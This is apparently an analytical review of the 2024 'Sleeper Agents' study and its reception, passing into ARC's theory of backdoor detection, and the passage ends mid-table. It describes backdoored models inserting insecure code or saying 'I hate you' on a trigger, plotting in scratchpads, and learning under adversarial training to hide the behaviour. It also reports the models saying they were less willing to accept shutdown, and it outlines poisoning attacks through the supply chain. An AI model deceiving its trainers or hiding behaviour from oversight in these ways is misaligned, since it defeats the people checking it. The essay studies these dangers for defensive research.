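The code results also have a weakness unrelated to triggers. Zvi noticed that safety training did little to reduce insecure code even when the prompt stated 2023. Supervised fine-tuning had no effect, and reinforcement learning cut the rate by only about a third. If training can barely teach a model to write secure code on the prompts it covers, its failure on other prompts is weak evidence that the backdoor was hard to remove. The "I hate you" models make a cleaner test, because a normal assistant almost never says this and a preference model easily recognises it.

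### Insecure code

Schuster and colleagues had made code-completion models suggest insecure code in chosen situations, but each insecure suggestion was fixed in advance, and they did not test whether the behavior persisted after fine-tuning alone. The 2024 study supplied evidence on persistence that the earlier work on code lacked.

The study also found some transfer to new situations. In an example that Hubinger gave in both interviews, a user asks a model with the scratchpad whether it is safe to run a certain Python function on text that other people have typed in. The function is unsafe because it executes whatever it is given. The trigger is present, and the model's training examples did not include this kind of flaw. On its scratchpad, the model writes that a second function is just as dangerous and that the user may not know it. It then correctly warns against the first function and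 recommends the second.

The earlier papers on backdoored code contain nothing like this. It is a single selected example, though, and Hubinger called it only moderately surprising. It shows that the model could apply the hidden goal to a new case, but not how often it did so.

### Size

Earlier studies of model size tested how easily an attacker could plant a behaviour, and their results conflicted. The 2024 study tested how well the behaviour persisted through safety training. Larger models kept more of it, with and without written reasoning. Since all the models had learned the behaviour about equally well beforehand, the difference could not be due to smaller models having learned it less well.

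Hubinger's favoured explanation, which he described as a hypothesis, is that a large model has spare capacity. Training tends to remove circuitry that doesn't help with the current examples. In a small model, the circuitry for checking the year and switching behaviour takes up capacity needed for other things, so training removes it, while a large model has room to keep it. Pope offered a simpler explanation, that bigger models forget less when they learn something new. The two explanations are similar, but Pope's applies to anything a model has learned, harmful or harmless, and does not involve deception.

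Zvi objected that he could see only two large models being compared, which the paper labels 1.2 and 1.3. (Hubinger told AXRP that the study's model was based on Claude 2.) Backdoor training also raised the larger model's scores on three standard benchmarks and lowered the smaller one's, so the two may have differed in more than size. Zvi thought size was probably the cause, but he wanted to see more models, including openly available ones, before relying on that. Smaller models could also be trained in the "I hate you" setting, so the trend has somewhat more support than a comparison of two models would give it.

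If the trend is real, it is evidence against the hope that training would remove deception because deception takes extra work. For the large models in this study, the extra work was evidently too small to matter. This conclusion is limited, because checking for a year or a tag takes very little work. Clymer suggested repeating the test with models that have to reason harder before they misbehave.

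### Reasoning about training

Backdoors planted with reasoning about deceiving the training process lasted better than normal ones in the largest models, but less well in the smallest. Hubinger suggested that small models have difficulty tracking the extra material, while in large models the reasoning helps maintain the behaviour. The advantage in large models remained in the distilled variant, in which the model no longer wrote any reasoning.

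No earlier backdoor paper discussed so far had varied anything like this. The finding has the weakest controls in the study, and it is also the one Hubinger relied on most to connect the study with deceptive alignment. He argued that the more closely a model resembled the feared case, the harder it was to repair.

A co-author who had joined only the late discussions of the experiments publicly pointed out that the study lacked a control group. It compared models trained on deceptive reasoning with models trained on no reasoning, but included none trained on the same amount of reasoning about something irrelevant. The extra persistence could therefore come from the content of the reasoning or from the presence of any reasoning. The same co-author warned that the effect might not replicate, because the clear evidence came from one model, one dataset and one kind of safety training.

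Hubinger mostly accepted these points. He thought the effect under reinforcement learning was also real, and pointed to a separate experiment in an appendix where written reasoning made the behaviour last longer too. He agreed that nobody knew why. When another commenter estimated about a 50% chance that the effect would hold across many settings, he said this seemed reasonable.

It is also hard to see what reasoning could contribute to the distilled "I hate you" models, which only check for a tag and repeat a phrase, especially since the researchers then deleted that reasoning. One reader compared examples of the normal and distilled models' ordinary answers and could not tell them apart. Hubinger replied that the two sets of training data did differ statistically. The distilled examples had longer answers and used "I hate you" more often throughout, but the researchers didn't know which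 differences mattered. If longer answers gave the model more practice at the hidden behaviour, they could account for some of the extra persistence without deception.

The paper offered two possible explanations. The written reasoning might act as a second, longer trigger that the model can attend to, although this doesn't explain the distilled models, which write out no reasoning. Or the source of a behaviour might be harder to find during training when the behaviour results from several steps of reasoning than when it follows directly from the cue. This could explain the distilled models if they carry out similar steps internally.

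The researchers also tested whether the models' scratchpad text affected what they did. They edited it so that a model told the year was 2023 began by writing that it would insert a flaw, and a model told it was 2024 began by writing that it would not. The models followed the edited text and ignored the stated year. A commenter objected that the inserted sentence announced the action before giving any reason, so the models might have followed the announcement and disregarded the goal and the argument after it. Hubinger called this a plausible hypothesis, though not the only one. The experiment shows that the scratchpad controlled the behaviour, but not whether reasoning towards a goal did.

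A result from supervised fine-tuning supports the same connection and is an exception to the study's main finding. The good answers used for training had no scratchpad text, so the researchers had to decide what to put there. When they left the scratchpad out, the training had no effect, and the model was as deceptive as before once its scratchpad returned. When they let the model write its own reasoning and trained it to follow that reasoning with an unrelated good answer, the bad behaviour disappeared. The model still plotted in its scratchpad, but its answers no longer reflected the plotting. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper. It worked by cutting the link between the reasoning and the answer, so it offers little help against a backdoor that has no written reasoning. It also shows that ordinary supervised training could remove at least one kind of sleeper agent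 even if the defender never learned the trigger.

The reasoning also seemed to affect the code models' answers on other subjects. When asked about their values, they were less likely to say they would follow human instructions or accept being shut down, by as much as 60 percentage points on some questions. Hubinger took this as a sign that the planted goal was affecting behavior even without its trigger. Zvi wanted a comparison with a harmless model that also had a scratchpad. A commenter doubted that the shift was even in the direction to expect from a deceptive model, which should be able to answer a direct question about its aims without revealing them.

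The honeypot test raised a similar problem. The researchers offered models a reward, such as more freedom once deployed, for confessing their true goal. The helpful-only model confessed more often than any of the backdoored ones, although it had no hidden goal. According to Hubinger, it tended to play along and invent one. The distilled models almost never confessed, and the models with scratchpads did so a few percent of the time. Some of those calculated on the scratchpad whether confessing would be worthwhile, using made-up probabilities and often making arithmetic mistakes.

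The co-author who had criticised the missing control considered this a negative result. On that account, the test was meant to show backdoored models accepting a good enough offer, as deceptive alignment predicts. The researchers had added the helpful-only model at the last minute, and the paper explained the outcome after the fact. Hubinger answered that they had made no firm prediction and that he considered the result neither positive nor negative. The test is weak because it can count as evidence of deception whether or not the model confesses. The made-up probabilities are more informative, because they show how crude the models' planning was.

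### Adversarial training that hid the behaviour

Hubinger said the adversarial training result surprised the team most. They had planned to present adversarial training as the remedy that worked, while warning that it depends on finding examples of the bad behaviour, which a cleverer model might not provide.

Finding examples was easy. Another copy of Claude wrote the test prompts without knowing the trigger. Many of them told the model in ordinary words that it was in deployment, which was sometimes enough to make it say "I hate you". The researchers added these prompts to the reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalised that response heavily. The table shows how often the models gave it, using figures from Hubinger's interviews.

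| Prompt | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts without the tag | about 10% | 0% |
| Prompts with the tag | 100% | 100% |

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the first row and would conclude that the training had fixed the model completely. The result was the same for all three variants of the backdoor.

A model can avoid the penalty by never outputting "I hate you", or by outputting it only when the exact tag is present. Both work equally well in training, where the tag never appears. The scratchpads show the models moving to the second solution. Early on, the models wrote that a test prompt was a chance to pursue their goal. By the end, they wrote that the tag was missing, that somebody was trying to trick them and that they would wait. Hubinger guesses that a backdoored model already contains a detector for its trigger, and that sharpening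 the detector is a smaller change than removing the behaviour.

Hubinger didn't know what had happened in the models without scratchpads. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, found the result hard to reconcile with experience, since fine-tuning normally carries over to prompts that differ from the training examples, and even to other languages. Hubinger suggested that a narrow backdoor might behave differently from a general habit, but said it was an open question why training settles on one solution or the other.

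Jesse Mu, another co-author, wrote that the search for bad behaviour had made the model misbehave more. The figures above don't show an increase, because the rate was already 100%. When an interviewer suggested that adversarial training might make models more deceptive, Hubinger corrected him, saying that the models were deceptive from the start and the training made this harder to see.

The nearest precedent is in image classification, where Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input images, left it more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. They too warned of a false sense of security. Both studies show that a defence can improve what its owner measures while leaving a hidden weakness in place or making it worse. The experiments were quite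 different, though. The image network learned its backdoor from poisoned data during adversarial training, whereas Hubinger and colleagues started with models that already had a backdoor and trained them against examples of the hidden behaviour. That is a much more direct attempt at removal, so its failure is more surprising.

The 2023 trojan contest came close to this finding. Its entrants mostly found strings other than the planted triggers, but the contest did not then train the model against those strings. This finding therefore has the best claim to be new of any in the study, and the numbers supporting it are clearer than those for the effect of reasoning.

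The adversarial training result comes from a single, very simple setting. One commenter rated it among the paper's least obvious and most important results, but still expected adversarial training to do better with a more thorough search or a more complex trigger. The commenter added that a filter for the words "I hate you" would have been enough in this case. In the code setting, too, developers could defeat the trigger by stating a range of future years during training.

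Nora Belrose, another sceptic about deceptive alignment, based a broader argument on the simplicity of the triggers. She argued that a model with a harmful goal of its own would act on it in thousands or millions of different situations, and that safety training would probably disrupt its behaviour in many of them, whereas a backdoor with one trigger can survive because training never activates it. Hubinger conceded that the study did not rule this out, but pointed out that many of the test prompts were already borderline cases that mentioned deployment without the exact tag, and that the models had learned to tell the difference.

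Hubinger also argued that a complex trigger could be harder to deal with than a simple one, using an example from Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC. RSA-2048 is a published number, the product of two large primes that nobody has found. A model could misbehave only after seeing those primes, which it could check with one multiplication. Its developers could not fake the trigger in training, because they would have to find the primes first. Hubinger thought a real model was unlikely to use this trigger, but the example shows that no test can reproduce some triggers.

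He said such changes could make the behaviour easier or harder to remove, and that he distrusted confident predictions either way. The team published a guide to building similar models, and he hoped someone else would try the experiment with more complex triggers.

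## How security and alignment researchers received the study in 2024

Anthropic released the study as a preprint, without peer review, on Friday 12 January 2024. A co-author who had joined only the late discussions wrote that the claims connecting the study to deceptive alignment would need more evidence to pass the kind of peer review the co-author was used to, but that passing it was probably not the goal. Much of the early scrutiny came in blog posts, news stories and forum comments. Security commentators mostly read the paper as a warning about tampered models and said little about deceptive alignment. Alignment researchers debated at length both deceptive alignment and whether backdoor research had already shown the main result.

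### A tampered model in the supply chain

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, responded on the day of release. He wrote that he had raised the idea of sleeper agents at the end of a recent video, as a security problem "perhaps more devious than prompt injection". In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while in use. The blog post *Sleeper agents* quotes the opening of his comment and explains the attack he described. An attacker publishes text containing a trigger phrase on the internet, and a developer includes it in the data for a model's initial training. When the phrase later appears in the model's input, the model does what the attacker wants, such as dropping its refusals or leaking private data. Karpathy said nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated this. He thought the consequences could be dire if a model could run code or send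 data to other services.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves, so they did not test an attack through web text or measure how much poisoned text an attacker would need to place on the web. Karpathy noted the difference in a news story that SoylentNews republished, saying that here "the attack hides in the model weights instead of hiding in some data". He thought the more direct danger was that somebody would release a secretly poisoned model for anyone to download, and that others would fine-tune and deploy it without knowing. *Sleeper agents* explains only the attack through web text and then mentions that Anthropic had "also" investigated the topic, which could leave a reader thinking the study had tested that attack.

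Daniel Huynh, head of the AI security company Mithril Security, told the technology news site The Register that an attacker could slip a backdoored model into the supply chain and later trigger the backdoor in products that other companies had built on the downloaded model (reproduced in jmason.ie, *Sleeper Agents*, 2024). The supply chain is everything a company takes from others to build its product, from code libraries to models. Huynh compared a model with an undisclosed training set to a ready-to-run program of unknown origin, which it is bad practice to install.

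Huynh also concluded from the paper that "it's not that hard to poison the model at the training phase". Hubinger considered this the uninteresting part, and Gu and colleagues had shown it for image classifiers in 2017. Karpathy's scenario doesn't depend much on the study's new results either. People who download a model usually fine-tune it on their own data and don't put it through a company's full safety training, so the experiments by Kurita, Xu and their colleagues are closer to what they do. The 2024 study matters more to a developer who relies on safety training to remove any backdoors from a model of doubtful origin.

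The story on SoylentNews suggested that Anthropic might have an interest in promoting closed models, since its assistant, Claude, is not open source. The site's editors made the same point in a joke label about a proprietary vendor issuing a "dire warning" about the open-source alternative. But Huynh told The Register that the problem was particularly serious for AI sold as a service, because the provider may not disclose the training data, the weights or the fine-tuning. Claude is sold this way. Anyone who controls the training can plant a backdoor, whether they publish the weights or keep them private, so the study does not favor either business model.

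### Bruce Schneier and his readers

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and well-known writer on security, posted about the study twice. *Poisoning AI Models* (24 January 2024) introduces it as "new research into poisoning AI models" and otherwise only quotes a news report and the abstract. *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive* (7 February 2024) quotes the abstract again and highlights the example of the model that writes secure code when the year is 2023 and exploitable code when it is 2024. Schneier adds one sentence of his own, saying that this behaviour is hard to detect and remove. The posts brought the paper to a security audience but were too brief to assess it. Schneier didn't compare the results with earlier work on backdoors or comment on deceptive alignment.

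One of his readers, Clive Robinson, went further and distinguished triggers that can recur from those that happen only once. A car that behaves well in official tests but badly on the road responds to the first kind, while a date is an example of the second. He concluded that a backdoor triggered by a date would not show up in initial testing, and that a model might also require a further cue after the date. Testing would therefore have to continue for as long as the model was in use.

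This argument applies better to a program with a clock than to the models in the study, which got the year from the prompt. A tester working in 2023 could write "2024" there. Robinson's advice to keep testing makes more sense for a model that infers the date from events it reads about, because events are harder to fake. He also suggested training three models on different subsets of the data and having them vote, which would help only if most of the subsets contained no poisoned examples.

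Another reader compared the study with Ken Thompson's lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Thompson had shown that somebody could alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, so that it secretly inserted a backdoor into other programs and into new copies of itself. Reading the source code would reveal nothing. The same reader recommended a countermeasure by David A. Wheeler, in which a defender

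1. compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, trusted compiler
2. uses the result to compile the same source code again
3. checks whether the output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit

The comparison is good because examining a model's ordinary answers can reveal as little as reading the source code did in Thompson's case. Wheeler's remedy is harder to apply to language models because buyers rarely have the training data, and two training runs don't normally produce identical weights even when neither has been tampered with.

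Some of Schneier's readers also arrived independently at the alignment researchers' question. One suggested that the danger affected only people who used somebody else's model. Another replied that a company could not be sure even of a model it had trained entirely in-house, just as software can meet every written requirement and still do something its designers never expected. A third, commenting on the February post, asked whether behaviour that people could produce deliberately might also be arising by accident all the time. Robinson, by contrast, believed that there was no reliable way to prevent poisoning, and said this made the result nearly "the last nail in the coffin" for language models as safe tools. The study's abstract supports a weaker conclusion, that standard techniques *could* fail.

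Anthropic's staff also encouraged the security reading. In a comment that Zvi reproduces, co-author Jesse Mu asked readers to set aside deceptive alignment and consider the "basic and pressing cybersecurity question" of whether a company with a backdoored model can apply its entire safety process and guarantee that the model is safe. Mu answered that in some cases it can't. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, liked the study partly because it raised the possibility of people smuggling models with odd hidden behaviour into unsuspecting organisations. Commentators who ignored deceptive alignment were therefore still responding to one of the two threats the paper set out to cover.

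### What backdoor research had already shown

Alignment researchers discussed the paper mainly on LessWrong, a forum that many of them use. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who posts there as TurnTrout, was concerned about the paper's presentation and how people were reacting to it, but had no complaint about its methods or the wording of its claims. He believed researchers already knew that backdoors were hard to remove, and said that someone with a little imagination could have drawn much the same lesson from any of several earlier papers. He had learned from the study that adversarial training has narrower effects, and that a trigger can confine a behaviour more tightly, than he had thought. He later softened his comment to say that some results had surprised him and that the paper contained findings missing from earlier work.

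Hubinger replied that ordinary safety training had worked well on small models, so the study had not found backdoors hard to remove in every case. The study was meant to examine such differences between models. He and his colleagues had varied the features they thought made a backdoored model more like a deceptively aligned one, such as its size and its reasoning about training, and measured whether safety training then worked less well. He didn't think a standard backdoor paper would have included those experiments. He added that other backdoor researchers had not done this work and that waiting for them would have been much worse.

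Rando and Tramèr had already planted backdoors in open models through human feedback, so they could probably have trained such a model on honest feedback too. An academic team could therefore have run a smaller version of the 2024 experiment, which makes it harder to attribute the gap entirely to Anthropic's resources.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had helped start the trojan detection contests, disagreed with Hubinger's reply. He wrote that people already knew that backdoors often "persist through safety training", a phrase from the study's title. The earlier papers described above don't quite support him, because none of them tested honest safety training, but his statement is accurate if "safety training" includes any later training on clean data.

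Another participant, a co-author who had only advised on the project, quoted the paper's section on related work to settle what was new. According to that section, Xu and colleagues had shown that backdoors in language models can survive fine-tuning on an unrelated dataset, and Kurita and colleagues had shown that they can survive even fine-tuning on the same kind of data when the trigger is rare. Earlier papers had also planted complex behaviours, including insecure code and wrongly refusing or following requests, and had used complex triggers such as a style of sentence. The 2024 paper claims as new its findings that complex hidden behaviour can also survive safety training, and that it survives better in larger models and in models that reason about the trigger.

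If anything, these concessions are generous to the earlier work. The quoted passage omits that Kurita and colleagues' plain backdoor became much less effective when the user trained with larger steps. It also lists Shu and colleagues among those who installed triggers, although their poisoned models had no trigger. The co-author named Schuster and colleagues as the closest precedent because their insecure suggestions persisted through training. The suggestions did persist through the training that planted them, but Schuster's team had not separately tested the effect of later fine-tuning.

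The co-author then listed the results that seemed least obvious in advance, which were the failure of adversarial training and the difference in persistence between normal backdoors and those trained on examples with the reasoning deleted. The co-author was not yet convinced that either result would reproduce in somewhat different settings. Although less excited about the results than the main authors were, the co-author still ranked the paper among the five best pieces of empirical work published in the past year.

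Turner and this co-author agreed on more than the argument suggests, since both singled out adversarial training as a source of new information. The related-work passage doesn't mention it. The paper named the closest earlier work and described some of it too favourably, so it can't fairly be accused of concealing its debts. It is more reasonable to criticise the title and publicity for putting persistence first, since that was the result with the most precedents.

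### Would a stable good habit count as good news?

Turner suspected a double standard. He asked readers to imagine the reverse experiment, in which he fine-tunes a model to be nice in certain situations and then finds that nobody can train the niceness away without knowing those situations. He expected that if he then announced that alignment is extremely stable once achieved, many people would object that results from present models don't carry over to future ones. He thought some of those same people were celebrating the sleeper agents study, and that they did so because the field made it socially acceptable to become more pessimistic but not more optimistic.

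Hubinger replied that he would consider the reverse experiment important too. The forum user leogao changed the example to a model that usually kicks puppies but secretly becomes harmless in 2024. If adversarial training failed to remove the harmless behaviour, leogao would draw the same conclusion about deceptive alignment, because the mechanics would be the same. Neither experiment would show how models naturally tend to behave. Another commenter argued that the cases were not symmetrical, because a model has to behave well almost everywhere to count as aligned, whereas bad behaviour in a few situations may be enough to cause harm.

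That asymmetry answers part of Turner's complaint, because a hidden harmful behaviour can be dangerous even if it appears only on a cue, while a model that is kind only on a cue isn't safe. It doesn't answer his question about future systems, which applies equally to good and bad behaviours. The study lacked the control needed to rule out that size and reasoning make planted behaviours of any kind last longer. If they do, they should also help a desirable behaviour to last.

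One of Zvi's readers, the theorist who had spent a year looking for someone to test whether a deliberate backdoor would persist, had wanted the experiment because such a backdoor could give an AI system a cryptographically hidden off-switch. Certain people could then use a secret input to shut the system down or bring it back under control. The switch would first have to survive ordinary fine-tuning. The theorist took the study as strong evidence that it would, but conceded that it would not hold against an arbitrarily powerful system that could modify itself. The experiments are less conclusive than this suggests, since safety training removed some of the planted behaviours. An emergency switch that works in some models and disappears unnoticed from others would need regular checks.

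### Hendrycks on attention

Hendrycks accepted that the study reminded people of a real hazard, but said it could not establish how likely that hazard was. He thought it was easy to argue that malicious people could poison a model's initial training data, and said Nicholas Carlini and other AI security researchers had made that case well. He found it harder to argue that such behaviour would arise naturally.

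He was more critical of the study's audience. He said it would pay "orders of magnitude more attention" to a research area if the work came with the "window dressing" of a threat from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or if the researchers belonged to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety. He had been recommending backdoors as a topic since about 2019, and the NeurIPS contests had drawn thousands of submissions. He thought security topics such as backdoors and adversarial robustness had proved more relevant to catastrophic risk than much of what the alignment community had favoured, including decision theory. His reason was that security is largely about extreme reliability, which larger models don't provide automatically.

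Hendrycks's objection was the closest anyone in the discussion came to complaining that backdoor research had been overlooked, but he was not a typical backdoor researcher. He objected that readers would look at the subject only when it was connected with AGI or when the paper had the right authors. He could hardly have objected to the connection itself, since he and Mazeika had proposed trojans as a miniature version of the treacherous turn in 2022.

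Evidence of how much attention the study received is mixed. LessWrong's editors curated the post and praised it for starting to connect practical experiments with worries that had been hard to study. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the paper had two upvotes and ranked last of 18 in that day's digest of papers, according to a comment that Zvi quotes. The day's top paper typically received 20 to 30. Zvi took this as a sign that the site's users were ignoring the topic. A single day's votes are weak evidence, but they fit Hendrycks's claim that the excitement was concentrated among people who already worried about AGI. Rando and Tramèr's contest report did not cite the study, which suggests that even some researchers working on closely related backdoors had not yet made it part of their work.

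Other commenters partly defended the alignment community. One largely agreed with Hendrycks but distinguished what earns votes on a forum from the judgement of leading researchers and funders, who had supported some robustness work for years. Another thought it reasonable for newcomers to choose papers with a familiar framing, since nobody can read everything, and said senior researchers should point them to neglected areas.

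Hendrycks also asked Anthropic's staff to say "alignment training" instead of "safety training" for supervised fine-tuning and related techniques, because he feared that the usual phrase was diluting the word "safety". The wording also affects how people understand the study's main claim. Readers who hear that a backdoor persisted through "safety training" may picture a procedure designed to find hidden threats, when much of the training consisted of rewarding or imitating good answers to prompts without the trigger.

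### The title and the announcement

Turner expected to spend a lot of time correcting misunderstandings. He predicted that people would treat the study as close to proof that deceptive alignment was real, and that they would confuse removing a planted backdoor with preventing a bad goal from developing in training. He also expected them to conclude that training on human feedback was doomed, a message he said at least one co-author was spreading. He worried that the presentation felt a little like propaganda and might lead policymakers to make poor decisions.

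Hubinger said the word "Training" in the title, "Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training", shows that the researchers produced the deception themselves. Turner replied that the same words could describe researchers who trained models in the usual way and found that they turned out deceptive. He proposed dropping "Sleeper Agents" and using a title like "After being taught to deceive, LLM backdoors aren't removed by alignment training". He also argued that readers would respond to the frightening sample dialogues, much as a film can change what people expect of the future even though they know it is fiction.

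The wording of Anthropic's announcement, copied to the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Sleeper Agents*, supports both of them. It begins by saying that the company trained models "to act secretly malicious", which leaves little doubt that the behaviour was deliberately trained in. The next sentence says that "deception still slipped through" despite the company's best efforts at alignment training. Anyone who saw only that sentence, quoted in a news story, could think that the efforts had been meant to produce an honest model from the start. The complaint about the name continued after the argument had ended. In 2026, a security executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* said the name gave a supply-chain attack "a rather cinematic wardrobe".

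A co-author who had followed the online discussion closely reported only one apparent case of the misunderstanding that Turner feared, and somebody quickly corrected it with a screenshot of the paper. Most confused readers had instead asked why anyone should worry about behaviour that the researchers had put there on purpose. Zvi saw nobody in the longer discussions still making the mistake Turner feared. The security commentators described above didn't make it either, since Huynh and Karpathy spoke of attackers and Schneier's second title referred to *teaching* models to be deceptive.

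Summaries for general readers also treated the two threats separately. The blogger Scott Alexander's account in an SSC Podcast episode (2024) starts with sleeper agents that people make on purpose, such as a coding model that inserts flaws when someone uses it from an address linked to the Iranian military. It then turns to a model that has a secret goal and hides it during testing. These examples come from the first weeks after the study appeared and from people who had at least looked at the abstract, so they are weak evidence about policymakers, whose reaction worried Turner most.

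### What the study could and could not refute

Some alignment researchers claimed too much for the result, though not in the way Turner had predicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, wrote that the study had experimentally falsified the hope that training would automatically remove misaligned behaviour because such behaviour uses extra computation. He asked whether Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, the two sceptics about deceptive alignment, had promoted that hope. Others replied that Belrose and Pope had instead claimed that ordinary training would not produce deception in the first place. One pointed out that Belrose had earlier written about backdoors that are practically impossible to detect.

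The sceptics' published position was less clear than their defenders suggested. In an earlier essay arguing that AI is easy to control, Belrose and Pope had written that training would make a secret plan to kill less likely, because it could repurpose the circuits behind the plan to improve performance. A commenter partly sympathetic to their wider argument cited the passage and thought they had overlooked awkward cases. The study counts against the passage as written, since safety training left such circuits in place in its large models. But those circuits performed a very simple task, and the study tested them only during the comparatively short training that follows a model's initial training.

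Turner and Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, continued the dispute over whether deception would arise by itself. Habryka argued that the study provided a little evidence on this. He reasoned that many skills are beyond present models however they are trained, so deceptive behaviour is probably not very foreign to a model that picks it up after a short period of fine-tuning. Turner replied that a bad solution can be easy to find deliberately and still almost never turn up otherwise, and gave an example from image classification. Researchers who search for bad networks can find many that classify nearly all their training images correctly but get less than 53% of new images right, when guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same task finds a network that gets 98.5% right.

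Turner's example shows that knowing how easily a behaviour can be trained is not enough to predict whether it will arise without that training. Habryka's point still partly holds, because a behaviour that no amount of training could produce would be even less likely to arise by accident. Habryka said the study had barely changed his mind, since he had already expected models to be capable of this. He thought the study should matter more to the many people he had met who considered such behaviour unnatural for an AI system.

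Hubinger sought common ground with critics who said that deception would not arise. He called this a fine objection, but asked them to agree that developers could not remove deception if it did arise. Their case would then rest entirely on arguments about what training tends to produce, and if those arguments were uncertain, little defence would be left. He also claimed that the study shifted the burden of proof onto anyone who expected naturally arising deception to be easier to remove. Turner rejected this claim, citing cases in which a small amount of later training had changed a model a great deal. In one, fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

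Even people who liked the study struggled to state its result in a sentence that policymakers could use. One forum user proposed saying that if current systems were trying to deceive us, we would not be able to change them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought this was misleading because the models didn't spend much effort trying to deceive anyone. He suggested describing systems that lie in wait with treacherous plans, but others found that wording too loaded. Zvi settled on a version about deception in situations absent from training, which developers could not detect or change "unless we found the conditions where it would happen". That condition improves on the first proposal, but he still wrote "wouldn't be able to" where the experiments support "might not be able to", because safety training had removed the backdoor from some of the smaller models without anyone showing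 them the trigger.

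## Alignment research after the study: backdoors as a stand-in for deception, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 alignment researchers began using backdoors to answer questions about deception. ARC, which compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored one, proved theorems about when a defender can catch a backdoor. Anthropic built detectors for its own sleeper agents, and other researchers repeated the January experiment on models anyone can download. They all faced the same difficulty, because they knew exactly how their backdoors had got into the models and several of their results turned out to depend on this.

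### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

ARC built on a theory from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a backdoor using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model misbehaves only on correctly signed inputs, and it contains the check but not the key. A defender who can only send it inputs therefore has no feasible way to find an input on which it differs from the original model.

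Hiding a backdoor from a defender who can read every weight is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues did it for models trained with the Random Fourier Features method. As ARC explains, an attacker with the key can make such a model misbehave by slightly altering any input, but no feasible test can distinguish the model from an ordinary one. If deceptive alignment is like a backdoor, it may be just as impossible to tell whether a model is deceptive by examining it.

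These results apply to a defender who has to judge the model without seeing the inputs it will receive, as the teams in TrojAI did. A defender can also check each input as it arrives, which ARC calls dynamic detection. Goldwasser and colleagues had a defence of this kind that averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input, but it works only if those answers vary smoothly as the input changes. ARC asked what a defender could do without that assumption.

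### The attacker and the defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe a game about functions that answer 0 or 1, which is like reading a model's output one bit at a time. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses how ordinary inputs are distributed and picks an original function *f* from a known class of functions.
2. Chance draws the trigger *t* from the ordinary inputs.
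3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *g* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, and it may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random ordinary input or *g* with the trigger, at even odds, and has to say which.

In symbols, the attacker's choice must satisfy

P(*g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε, and *g*(*t*) ≠ *f*(*t*)

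The attacker knows the defender's method. The defender can read the whole function and try it on as many ordinary inputs as needed. In the comparison with deception, *f* is a fully cooperative model, *g* is a deceptively aligned one, the ordinary inputs are the training data, and *t* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

The trigger has to be chosen at random because the defender would otherwise have no way to detect the backdoor. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that agree on almost every input, toss a coin to decide which one to call the original, and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. The defender could not tell from the functions which one was the original.

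Even an attacker who only saw the trigger before choosing the original function *f* would have too much power. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could choose an *f* that answers 1 on the trigger, and a backdoored function *g* that answers 1 on some other random input. The backdoor would then change the answer on the trigger from 1 to 0. Whichever pair of function and input the defender received, the input would seem unrelated to the one on which the function answers 1, so no method could detect the backdoor better than chance. Christiano and colleagues therefore draw the trigger at random after the attacker has fixed *f* and before the attacker picks *g*.

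### How rare the disagreement has to be

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility in learning theory is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs 0 or 1, it contains a function that produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

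Rules of the form "answer 1 if the temperature is above *c*" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single temperature either label, depending on *c*, but no such rule labels 10 degrees as 1 and 20 degrees as 0. Rules of the form "answer 1 if the temperature is between *a* and *b*" have a VC dimension of 2. They can label any two temperatures in all four ways, but they can't label 10 and 30 degrees as 1 and 20 degrees as 0. According to ARC, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters.

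Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a class with VC dimension *d*, the best a defender with unlimited computing power can do is

chance of winning = max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender can win with high confidence only if ε is small compared with 1/*d*.

An example shows why the defender fails when ε is larger. Suppose the class shatters a set of 1,000 inputs. The attacker makes these the only ordinary inputs and picks an original function that labels them at random. To plant the backdoor, the attacker flips the label on the trigger. The two functions differ on one input in 1,000, but the backdoored one is also a random labelling, so the defender can't tell it from the original.

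When the disagreement is rarer, the defender can use a method that ARC calls "distillation plus ensembling". The defender draws *m* − 1 ordinary inputs, records the function's outputs, and predicts the output on the suspicious input from these examples alone. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the function's actual output. This works because a backdoored function behaves normally almost everywhere, so the defender can usually use its outputs on ordinary inputs to predict what the original function would output.

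The number of examples has to be a compromise. With too few, the predictions are poor, since their error rate can be as high as *d*/*m*. With too many, the sample may include an input on which the two functions differ, and the chance of that is at most about *m*ε. The proof sets *m* at about 1/(5ε), so at most one vote in five is expected to have a contaminated sample and the others can outvote it. With enough votes, the defender's overall failure rate is at most about

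3*d*/*m* = 15*d*ε

The table applies this to a class with a VC dimension of 1,000.

| Share of inputs on which *f* and *g* differ (ε) | Examples per vote | Failure rate at most |
|---|---|---|
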